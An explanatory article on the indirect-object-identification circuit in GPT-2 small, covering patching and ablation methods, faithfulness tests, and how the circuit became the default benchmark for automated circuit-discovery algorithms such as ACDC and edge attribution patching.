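# The indirect-object-identification circuit as an overused interpretability benchmark

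## What is the IOI circuit, and what does it mean to find a circuit?

The indirect-object-identification (IOI) circuit is a set of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and these heads are mainly responsible for selecting that name. Wang, Variengien and colleagues published this description in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety.

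The IOI paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Most earlier studies had either explained simple behaviours in small models or sketched complicated behaviours in larger ones. The IOI paper gave a part-by-part account of a natural language task in a real, if small, language model. Finding the parts took a lot of manual work, and researchers soon began writing algorithms to automate the search. They needed a problem with a known answer to test these algorithms on, and the IOI circuit offered one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) noted in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that it had become the most studied circuit in any language model. It is less clear how far success on this task predicts success elsewhere, which depends on details of the model, the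 task and the measurements.

### GPT-2 small as a graph

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2's training objective as predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI did not train the model specifically on indirect objects. GPT-2 small is the smallest of four versions, with roughly 120 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the largest.

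The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual description of how it processes them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running sum, a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token and its place in the text. It then passes through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network). Every head and MLP reads the current sum, computes something from it, and adds the result back. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. A higher logit means a higher probability.

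MLPs work on one position at a time. Only attention heads carry information between positions, so any task that involves comparing two names in a sentence depends on them. A head compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each position up to and including the current one. The better the match, the more weight the head gives that position when it reads information. The information it carries over comes from value vectors computed at the same positions. The head mixes these vectors by weight and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Researchers say a head "attends to" a token when much of this weight falls on that token's position.

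Because each component adds its output to a running sum, that output is available to all later components, not only those in the next layer. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later one whose input includes its output. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) counts 158 nodes in GPT-2 small: 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the token input and the logits. A single head in the twelfth layer can receive input from 144 nodes, which are the embeddings and the 13 components in each of the 11 earlier layers. Each of these can feed the head's query, key or value, which makes 432 edges into one head. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for the whole model.

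A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes or the edges between them, that supposedly carries out one behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits made of heads and MLPs with circuits made of individual MLP neurons, and gets quite different results. Wang and colleagues worked with heads, but treated the same head at two token positions as two different nodes. Their circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-and-position pairs. They left the MLPs intact throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all the MLPs after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so the MLPs matter in some way that the circuit does not describe.

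### The task

An IOI sentence mentions two people and then repeats one of them. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Wang and colleagues label "Mary" IO, for indirect object. John is the subject, so the first "John" is S1 and the second is S2. The last word, "to", is END, where the model has to produce its answer. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by putting random names, places and objects into 15 templates.

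A simple procedure solves every IOI sentence: list the names, cross out any name that occurs twice, and output what is left. The researchers chose the task largely because it uses real English but has a right answer that follows from a one-line rule.

They measured performance mainly by the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

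A positive value means that the model ranks "Mary" above "John". Because probabilities grow exponentially with logits, a difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this measure more than the alternatives. Each component adds its own piece to the running sum that forms the final vector, so (apart from a rescaling step at the end) it also adds its own piece to the logit difference, and researchers can measure how much a given head contributed. The measure also ignores components that raise the logits of both names equally, such as any that only make it more likely that a name comes next.

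The logit difference measures how much higher the model scores "Mary" than "John", not whether it would output "Mary". GPT-2 small ranks the correct name above the other in 99.3% of the sentences, yet it gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%. The difference can also grow because the logit for "John" fell while the logit for "Mary" stayed the same.

### How the heads arrive at "Mary"

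Wang and colleagues' account begins at the second "John", where the model has enough information to detect that the name is repeated. Two groups of heads detect this in different ways.

Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name directly. At the second "John", they attend to the first and write to the residual stream that the token has occurred before and where.

Induction heads, which are common in language models, detect the repeated name through the word that followed it the first time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines them by two properties, both visible on text with the pattern [A][B] … [A]. At the second [A], the head attends to [B], the token that followed the first [A] (prefix matching), and raises the logit of [B] (copying). The induction head relies on a previous-token head earlier in the model, which records at [B]'s position that the preceding token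 was [A]. In the example, [A] is "John" and [B] is "went". A previous-token head records at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and at the second "John" the induction heads use that record to attend to "went".

The heads' output would ordinarily raise the score for "went" as the next word. In the IOI circuit, it instead signals that "John" is a repeat and indicates where the name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads encode that position.

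S-inhibition heads act at "to", where they attend to the second "John" and move the signal from there into the queries of the later name mover heads. This lowers the name movers' attention to both occurrences of "John". The name movers also act at "to". They attend to names earlier in the sentence and raise the logit of whichever name they attend to. Because their attention to "John" is reduced, they attend mostly to "Mary".

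The circuit has two more classes of heads. Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, whereas name movers raise it. Backup name mover heads normally contribute little but take over much of the copying when a researcher removes the main name movers.

| Class | Heads (layer.head, counting from 0) | Acts at | Attends mainly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
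| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies by head |

Some of these assignments are better supported than others. Wang and colleagues checked the name movers by calculating what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have such diffuse attention patterns that Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

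### Removing a part to see what it does

Researchers test whether a model depends on a head by interfering with the head and seeing whether the model's output changes, because where the head attends does not establish this. Ablation is one way to interfere. It replaces a component's output with something uninformative, and three replacements are common.

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit of every name, because a name should come next, and a further 2 to the name it is copying. On the Mary-and-John sentence, it therefore adds 6 to "Mary" and 4 to "John". Suppose the rest of the model contributes 9 to "Mary", 8 to "John" and 12 to "the".

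| What replaces the head's output | "Mary" | "John" | "the" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (intact model) | 9 + 6 = 15 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Zero | 9 + 0 = 9 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Its mean over sentences with many different names | 9 + 4 = 13 | 8 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Its output on a sentence where "John" is the answer | 9 + 4 = 13 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 12 | −1 |

Zero ablation removes everything the head contributes, including the information that a name should come next, so the model's top choice becomes "the". Zero is also an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on the head's typical output as a fixed offset, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. Mean ablation preserves the 4 that every name receives, but the extra 2 nearly disappears from the average because it goes to a different name in each sentence. In general, mean ablation removes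 what varies across the sentences and keeps what they have in common.

The bottom row shows counterfactual ablation, more often called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, saves the head's output, and pastes it into the run on the first. Here the pasted value favours the wrong name, and the head seems to contribute 4 points of logit difference, compared with 2 under the other two methods. Both figures are valid, because patching measures the effect of reversing the head's information, while the other methods measure the effect of removing it.

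Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual prompt matters. Swapping which person is the subject, as above, reveals the components that track who receives the drink. But both prompts then repeat a name, so a head that only detects repetition will look irrelevant. Hanna and colleagues instead change only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues took their averages over what they call the ABC distribution, the same sentence templates filled with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would still have carried the information that a name was repeated.

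Researchers can also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Replacing a node's output changes what every later component receives, while replacing an edge changes what only one component receives. For example, a researcher could corrupt what duplicate-token head 3.0 passes to S-inhibition head 8.6 and leave head 3.0's other connections alone. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes.

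The direction of the patch also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish pasting counterfactual values into a normal run, which shows which components are necessary for the behaviour, from pasting normal values into a counterfactual run, which shows which components are sufficient to restore it. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour. Corrupting one changes nothing, so a search that corrupts components one at a time will miss both, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour requires both heads, corrupting either one disrupts it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

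### From single heads to a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the routine that most circuit studies follow. Researchers pick a behaviour, with a dataset and a metric for it, and decide what the nodes of the graph should be. Then they patch repeatedly, discarding whatever the behaviour does not need.

Wang and colleagues traced the IOI circuit backwards from the model's output with a technique they named path patching, which isolates the direct influence of one head on another component. While running the model on an IOI sentence, they replaced one head's output with its output on a matching ABC sentence, held all other heads at their original values, and recorded what the receiving component computed. They then ran the IOI sentence again, setting only that component to its recorded value, and measured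 the fall in the logit difference.

Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits caused large falls in the logit difference, so these heads were labelled name movers. Tracing which heads influence the name movers' queries then led to the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the S-inhibition heads' values led to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and tracing the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads.

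Ordinary activation patching then helped show what information passes between the classes of heads. The S-inhibition heads might steer the name movers away from the word "John", or away from the position where "John" first appeared. To test this, the team patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. With the original outputs, the average logit difference was 3.55. It fell to 1.77 when the outputs carried the wrong name but the right position, and to −0.99 when they carried the right name but the wrong position, which means the model now favoured the subject. The outputs therefore carry both kinds of information, and position has the larger effect.

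### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A list of important heads might still omit necessary heads or include unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for this, and researchers still use them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, applies all three to a new circuit.

In their notation, M is the full model and C is the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference over IOI sentences when every head outside the circuit is set to its mean ABC value. F(M) is the same average for the intact model. C∖K is the circuit with a set of its heads, K, also ablated.

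**Faithfulness** asks whether the circuit performs like the whole model. The gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

should be small. Many later papers report a proportion instead. Miller and colleagues use the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovers, so a model at 4 and a circuit at 3 give 75%. Hanna and colleagues measure from the model's performance on the counterfactual prompts, b′, up to its performance on the normal ones, b, and score a circuit with performance m as (m − b′)/(b − b′). If the counterfactual prompts swap the answer and b′ is −4, the same circuit gets 7/8, or 87.5%. Faithfulness figures from two papers are therefore not comparable until one knows which formula, and which ablation, lies behind each.

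Hanna and colleagues also test edges where Wang and colleagues tested heads. Each component v receives the sum

Σ [ i · z + (1 − i) · z′ ]

over all its incoming edges, where i is 1 for an edge in the circuit and 0 for any other, z is the sending component's output in the current run, and z′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. With every i at 1 this is the ordinary model on the ordinary sentence.

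**Completeness** asks whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. A circuit can be faithful and still fail. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two separate sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which can do the whole task. C₁ alone matches the model perfectly, but it is only half of the explanation. The omission shows up when both the circuit and the model lose the same parts. Ablate all of C₁, and the proposed circuit has nothing left while the model carries on with C₂. So the requirement is that for every subset K of the circuit,

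|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. When K is empty this is just faithfulness. Nobody can check the condition in full, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads, and finally subsets that a greedy search built up one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible.

**Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit belongs there. The obvious check, removing a head v and looking for a drop, fails when another head can cover for it: in the two-part example no single removal does any damage. The test therefore allows the researcher to take out some other heads first. For each v in C there should be a set K, not containing v, for which

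|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With C₂ already gone, removing one head from C₁ breaks the behaviour, and that head has earned its place. (The formula in the body of the IOI paper contains a misprint. The version here matches the paper's own figure caption and the course notes by Yao and Prakash (2024), in *Circuit Discovery*.)

Many later studies drop the third requirement. Heimersheim and Nanda write that researchers typically claim only to have found a set of components that is enough to produce the behaviour, not the smallest such set.

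## How did one circuit become the default test for circuit-discovery methods?

Wang and colleagues presented the IOI circuit as an explanation of one behaviour, not as a test for other people's methods. They compared it to a model organism, a species that biologists study closely, hoping to learn about others. Four years later, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) says that they introduced the IOI task as "a tractable benchmark". The circuit's role began to change in 2023, with the first algorithms for automated circuit discovery.

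### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in the IOI paper and used it to trace the circuit. They needed it because ordinary activation patching mixes direct and indirect effects. If changing an early head's output lowers the logit difference, the head may have acted on the logits directly or through any of the heads in between. Path patching holds those heads at their normal values but lets the MLPs recompute, so an influence that travels from one head to another through an MLP counts as direct. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

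Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths through a model. All four authors worked at Redwood Research, where the IOI paper came from. Their method can be shown on a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

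The input x appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Numbering the copies makes it possible to change one path and leave the others alone:

G = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose a researcher believes that the path through both layers does not matter. To test this, they set x₃ to a counterfactual prompt and the other three copies to the original. If the output barely changes, the result is consistent with the hypothesis. To test a fuller hypothesis that lists all the paths that matter, the researcher feeds the counterfactual prompt to every other path at once.

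Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried this on two behaviours, neither of which was IOI. In a two-layer model made only of attention heads, they tested the standard account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head supplies the key that an induction head matches. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing and 100% matches the model's loss on every example. Adding paths in stages, including some that let the heads match several preceding tokens, raised the score to 73.5%. The second behaviour was how GPT-2 small completes a number range such as "The organization estimates that 40-". Keeping the paths through 8 of the model's 144 heads recovered 98.0% of the effect.

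The best-known success of path patching is the circuit that its inventors built it to find. That circuit is weak evidence for the technique, because nobody had an independent list of the right heads to compare it with. The circuit may still be correct, and Wang and colleagues checked it in other ways. But if path patching tends to overlook some kind of component, the reference circuit probably lacks it too, and a later method that finds it will score lower.

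### How ACDC prunes a model

Conmy and colleagues set out to automate the repeated patching. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the whole model and deletes the edges that seem to make little difference. It deletes an edge by replacing the value the edge carries with the value it would carry on a counterfactual prompt.

To measure the difference, ACDC normally uses KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

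D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) )

P(t) is the probability that the full model gives to token t, Q(t) is the pruned model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Unlike the logit difference, which depends on two names, KL divergence depends on the whole prediction.

The algorithm then works as follows:

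1. Sort the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first node and go through the edges that enter it, starting with those from the latest layers.
3. Delete one edge, run the pruned model on the prompts, and compute its KL divergence from the full model.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat this for every node, keeping the earlier deletions in place.

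If G is the full model, H is the current circuit and H′ is the circuit without the edge, the rule in step 4 is to delete the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

For example, suppose τ is 0.05 and the current divergence is 0.10. If deleting an edge raises the divergence to 0.12, that edge is removed, but if deleting the next one raises it from 0.12 to 0.30, that edge is kept. Working backwards helps because a node with no remaining outgoing edges can't affect the output, so every edge into it will also be removed.

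The threshold applies to each deletion, not to the total, so many small losses can add up to a large one. Because ACDC never retests an edge, the order of the tests can also matter, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it did.

With the threshold τ at 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads on IOI, all of them in the reference circuit. The run took eight minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues do not list, such as 9.2 and 11.11. In their abstract, Conmy and colleagues instead report a result from Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges on that task, all of which human researchers had already found.

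### Turning the circuit into an answer key

A few good examples do not show how well an algorithm works in general, so Conmy and colleagues wanted a score. They took five behaviours with known circuits and treated circuit discovery as a classification problem, in which the algorithm has to decide whether each edge in the model belongs to the known circuit.

Besides IOI and Greater-Than, the five included Docstring, in which a four-layer attention-only model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two were tiny models that a program called Tracr had compiled from known algorithms, so their correct circuits follow from how they were built. For IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, the circuit treated as correct is the one human researchers reported.

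IOI posed a further difficulty because Wang and colleagues had given a list of heads and a diagram with arrows between classes of heads, but no list of edges. To get edges, Conmy and colleagues took each arrow and connected every head in the first class to every head in the second. Depending on the arrow, the connection went to the receiving head's query or to both its key and its value.

This rule produces 124 edges between heads:

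- The two previous-token heads connect to the keys and values of the four induction heads, which gives 2 × 4 × 2 = 16.
- The three duplicate-token and four induction heads connect to the keys and values of the four S-inhibition heads, which gives 7 × 4 × 2 = 56.
- The four S-inhibition heads connect to the queries of the 13 name movers of all three kinds, which gives 4 × 13 = 52.

Conmy and colleagues also counted all connections between these heads and the MLPs, the input and the output, for a total of 1,041 edges out of 32,923 in the model by their count. Nearly nine-tenths of the "correct" edges involve an MLP, the input or the output. Wang and colleagues had left the MLPs alone, so much of the answer key consists of edges that the original study never examined one by one. The key also treats a head as the same node at every position in the sentence, whereas the original study distinguished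 between positions.

With the key in place, two numbers describe any circuit that an algorithm returns:

true-positive rate = correct edges kept / 1,041

false-positive rate = other edges kept / 31,882

A strict threshold gives low true-positive and false-positive rates, and a loose one gives high rates of both. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for many thresholds produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 1 for an algorithm that ranks all the correct edges above all the others, and about 0.5 for one that ranks edges at random.

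Because so few edges are correct, a low false-positive rate can still mean many wrong edges. At a rate of 10%, a circuit contains about 3,200 wrong edges, three times the number of correct ones in the whole key. Any useful circuit would have a rate below 10%, but that range takes up only a tenth of the curve's horizontal axis. Conmy and colleagues mention that their circuits with more than a tenth of the model's edges are probably not very important for circuit discovery but supply most of the points on the curves.

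They compared ACDC with two older pruning methods that they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which components to keep. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a quick estimate based on gradients. These are the areas for IOI:

| Measure the search uses | What replaces a deleted component or edge | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Value on a counterfactual prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
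| Logit difference | Value on a counterfactual prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC comes first in the top row, which is the setting recommended in the ACDC paper, and loses to HISP in the other three. A researcher who saw only the top row would think ACDC the best of the three methods at finding the IOI circuit, but one who used the logit difference, the measure from the original IOI paper, would rank it below HISP.

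Part of the reason is that a search can push the logit difference too far. ACDC searches for circuits that keep this number high, and deleting parts that lower it, such as the negative name movers, can raise it well above the full model's value. Conmy and colleagues found small IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, against about 4 for the model. Such a circuit does the task very well but doesn't describe how GPT-2 small does it. KL divergence penalises departures from the full model in either direction.

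The best setting for IOI did not carry over to the other tasks either. On one of the compiled models, which reverses a list, ACDC scored 0.200 with counterfactual values and a perfect 1.000 with zeros. The paper's main text lists this task among ACDC's wins, but its table of areas has HISP ahead, at 0.577. On Docstring, ACDC stayed above 0.9 throughout. Greater-Than was more like IOI, and ACDC's score fell from 0.853 to 0.461 when the search switched from KL divergence to the task's own measure.

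Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the methods are very sensitive to the choice of corrupted data, that ACDC "is not robust", and that it fails in some settings. They also warned that the human-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones, which limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. Their IOI runs used only 50 sentences, all from one template.

They also offered a test that does not require a published circuit for comparison. On an induction task, they plotted each circuit's KL divergence from the full model against its number of edges, reasoning that a small circuit with a low divergence is unlikely to contain much that is irrelevant. They then repeated the search on scrambled versions of the model. A method that finds apparently good circuits in a scrambled model may be finding circuits that do not exist, and HISP and SP were somewhat more prone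 to this than ACDC. Both kinds of test had weaknesses, but the comparison with published circuits gave a single number that was easy to understand and easy for later papers to improve on.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) published the next paper, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, within months. They wanted to avoid ACDC's main use of compute, running the model again for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has more than 30,000 edges, and larger models have far more.

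Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of every edge at once. It builds on attribution patching, in which a gradient takes the place of the repeated runs. A gradient measures how much the output would change for a very small change in each internal value. If the output responded in a straight line, multiplying the gradient by the size of the real change would give the exact effect of patching. EAP assumes that it does:

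Δₑ = (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ · ∂L/∂e_clean

Here e_clean and e_corr are the vectors that an edge carries on the normal and corrupted prompts, and L is the measure of performance, such as the logit difference. Suppose an edge carries only two numbers, (1, 3) on the normal prompt and (2, 1) on the corrupted one. The change is (1, −2), so if the gradient is (0.5, 0.4), the estimated effect is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.3. Corrupting this edge should therefore lower the logit difference by 0.3. EAP computes this score for every edge, averages it over many pairs of prompts, and keeps the k edges whose scores are furthest from zero.

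The calculation takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass to compute the gradients. One backward pass is enough because each component's input is the sum of the edges that enter it. A small change in any of these edges has the same effect as the same change in the sum, so they all share one gradient.

EAP cannot use KL divergence from the full model as its measure. On the normal prompt the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used the logit difference for IOI instead. ACDC does badly with that measure, so they ran ACDC with both KL divergence and the logit difference.

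"Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery" compared the methods on IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than, again by the area under the ROC curve. EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks and the highest average, but ACDC with KL divergence beat it on the other task. This departed less from the earlier results than the title suggests. HISP uses the same gradient estimate as EAP, apart from a sign and a rescaling, but applies it to components instead of edges, and it had already beaten ACDC on IOI whenever the search used the logit difference.

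Syed and colleagues also found that the estimates were mostly inaccurate. On Docstring, they compared each edge's score with the true effect of patching it and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. They took the fitted line to mean that EAP also made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the worst cases, they moved gradually from the normal value to the corrupted one and found that the output changed quickly at first, then levelled off or turned back. A straight line drawn from the starting point therefore overestimated the change.

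They chose Docstring for this check because its model is small. Patching every edge in GPT-2 small one at a time would have taken too much compute, so they did not measure how accurate the estimates were on IOI.

EAP can beat a method that patches properly, despite being a poor approximation to patching, because the ROC curve depends only on whether the correct edges tend to rank ahead of the others. EAP can therefore get the size of most effects wrong and still do well. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Edges leaving the name movers and negative name movers stood out most clearly, while the scores for edges leaving the earlier classes of heads centred on zero. A high AUC is much stronger evidence that EAP can sort likely edges from unlikely ones than that its scores measure what each edge does.

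Syed and colleagues therefore suggested running EAP first and then using ACDC on the remaining edges. The combination did better than EAP alone on Docstring. They repeated the warning that circuits found by people are imperfect, and added that this kind of score is unavailable for any task that nobody has yet understood. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) presents EAP as a step between attribution patching and EAP-IG, the variant that averages gradients at several points.

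### Why researchers kept using it

IOI became the default partly because it had a published account of which heads matter and what each one does, which most tasks lack. Such an account is also useful to researchers who are not designing a search algorithm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studies how the rest of a model responds when a researcher alters some of its components to different degrees. The researchers first tested components they had picked themselves, using a fact-checking task in four models about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. They then moved to IOI because the model, the task and the roles of the heads were all settled before their work began, so they could not have chosen them to suit their theory. That is a good reason to use the circuit, especially when IOI is an extra check on a result from elsewhere.

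The form of the answers also helps, because the right completion of an IOI sentence is a single token and the alternative is one other name. Wang and colleagues drew names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from a list of 20 common words. All of these were one token long, so that corresponding words would line up from sentence to sentence. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* lists the single-token answer, the controlled templates and the existing literature among its reasons for choosing IOI. The study also needed a task that GPT-2 small sometimes fails, and by its measure the model is right about 80% of the time.

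Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) found in *IBCircuit* that their method beat ACDC on IOI but lost to it on Greater-Than. They suggest that the Greater-Than circuit may be harder to learn because the task has many correct answers (any later year will do), but they did not test this explanation. If they are right, success on IOI depends partly on the task having a single correct answer, which most uses of language do not have.

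Most search methods also need each prompt paired with a counterfactual of the same length, and researchers who choose IOI can use pairs that already exist. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a software library from the company Lexsi Labs, argue that the difficulty of making such pairs for ordinary data has "kept circuit discovery largely confined to the canonical task set". Their own pairing tool had to drop 69 of 334 prompts about harmful requests because the two versions did not line up.

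Wang and colleagues also released their code, and Conmy and colleagues released ACDC together with the list of 1,041 edges, so later researchers could reproduce the test without converting the circuit diagram into edges again. In CircuitKIT, IOI is a built-in task that users select by name. The test can also run quickly. On GPT-2 small, Seth and colleagues needed 66 seconds to find and evaluate a circuit with EAP, and 55 minutes with ACDC. Speed matters most for methods that need many runs, since exhaustive patching was too slow for Syed and colleagues even on this model.

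Several of the papers also share authors. Arthur Conmy is an author of the IOI, ACDC and EAP papers, Alexandre Variengien worked on both IOI and Greater-Than, and Stefan Heimersheim worked on both Docstring and ACDC. The first automated methods and the circuits used to test them therefore came from a small, connected group. This isn't improper, since people who have spent months on a circuit are well placed to build tests from it. ACDC also copies the patching routine used in the earlier circuit studies, so any agreement between its results and theirs comes partly from the shared procedure.

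After that, the habit of testing on IOI could sustain itself. Bian and colleagues chose IOI and Greater-Than "for fair comparison with previous work", and each paper that makes this choice adds to the results that later papers can compare against. General accounts of the field also reinforce the habit among newcomers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the IOI study "the standard for manual tracing".

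### Where later methods were tested

The table below lists some methods and toolkits published between 2023 and 2026. They come from works already known to be relevant and from one literature search that included the name of the task, so the table favours papers that use IOI and is not evidence of how common the task is in the field.

| Method | Tasks and models | Was IOI the main test? |
|---|---|---|
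| Generalised path patching, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2023 | Induction in a two-layer model; number ranges in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL | No |
| ACDC, Conmy and colleagues, 2023 | IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small; Docstring and induction in small attention-only models; two compiled models | No, one of five tasks with a known circuit |
| EAP, Syed and colleagues, 2023 | IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small; Docstring | No, one of three |
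| IBCircuit, Bian and colleagues, 2025 | IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small; IOI in GPT-2 XL | One of two, and the only task in the larger model |
| Singular-vector masks, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025 | IOI, Greater-Than and gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small | Yes, for the comparison with known heads and the main worked example |
| CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues, 2026 | IOI in GPT-2 small for all 13 algorithms; IOI and Greater-Than in six models for EAP-IG; several other tasks | Yes, for checking whether a circuit is correct |

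Researchers tested all of these methods on at least one task besides IOI, usually Greater-Than, another template task in GPT-2 small whose circuit people worked out by hand. IOI's special position shows when researchers had room for only one task. Bian and colleagues chose it to test whether their method scales, and Seth and colleagues chose it to test whether their algorithms find the right answer.

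IBCircuit gets rid of the counterfactual prompts during the search. It mixes random noise into the output h of each head,

ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is the noise and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The method learns all the values of λ together, in a way that rewards noise but penalises any change in the model's predictions. Heads that keep a high λ are the ones that the model cannot do without, and they form the circuit. A similar formula covers edges. On IOI, the resulting circuits matched the reference heads better than those from ACDC, SP or attribution patching. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has more than 2.2 million edges, IBCircuit produced a higher logit difference than EAP for circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. This shows that the method can run on a model more than ten times as large. Whether it would still do well there on a different task is another matter, and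 Greater-Than had already given a less favourable result in the small model.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) look inside the heads. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into independent directions, and learn which directions the model needs for a task. On IOI, a model reduced to about 9% of the directions chose the same answer as the original 77% of the time, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Many of the remaining directions lie in heads that Wang and colleagues had named, which Ahmad and colleagues take as support for their method.

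Ahmad and colleagues study name mover head 9.6 most closely. One direction in it separates names from actions, another responds to the people in the sentence, and a third picks out the first token of any text. If this is right, "name mover" describes only part of what the head does. This point would have been hard to make with an unfamiliar head, because readers would have had no earlier description to compare it with. On Greater-Than, the reduced model chose the same answer as the original only 33% of the time. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know whether the method works beyond GPT-2 small and the standard tasks.

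Researchers also reuse prompts from earlier papers. Ahmad and colleagues took corrupted prompts from the datasets for Edge Pruning, a 2024 method by Bhaskar and colleagues that also searches for circuits by removing edges. Ahmad and colleagues cite the Edge Pruning work among the earlier studies that found head 9.6 important for IOI. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses several variants of the IOI sentence to examine circuits in two newer models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small.

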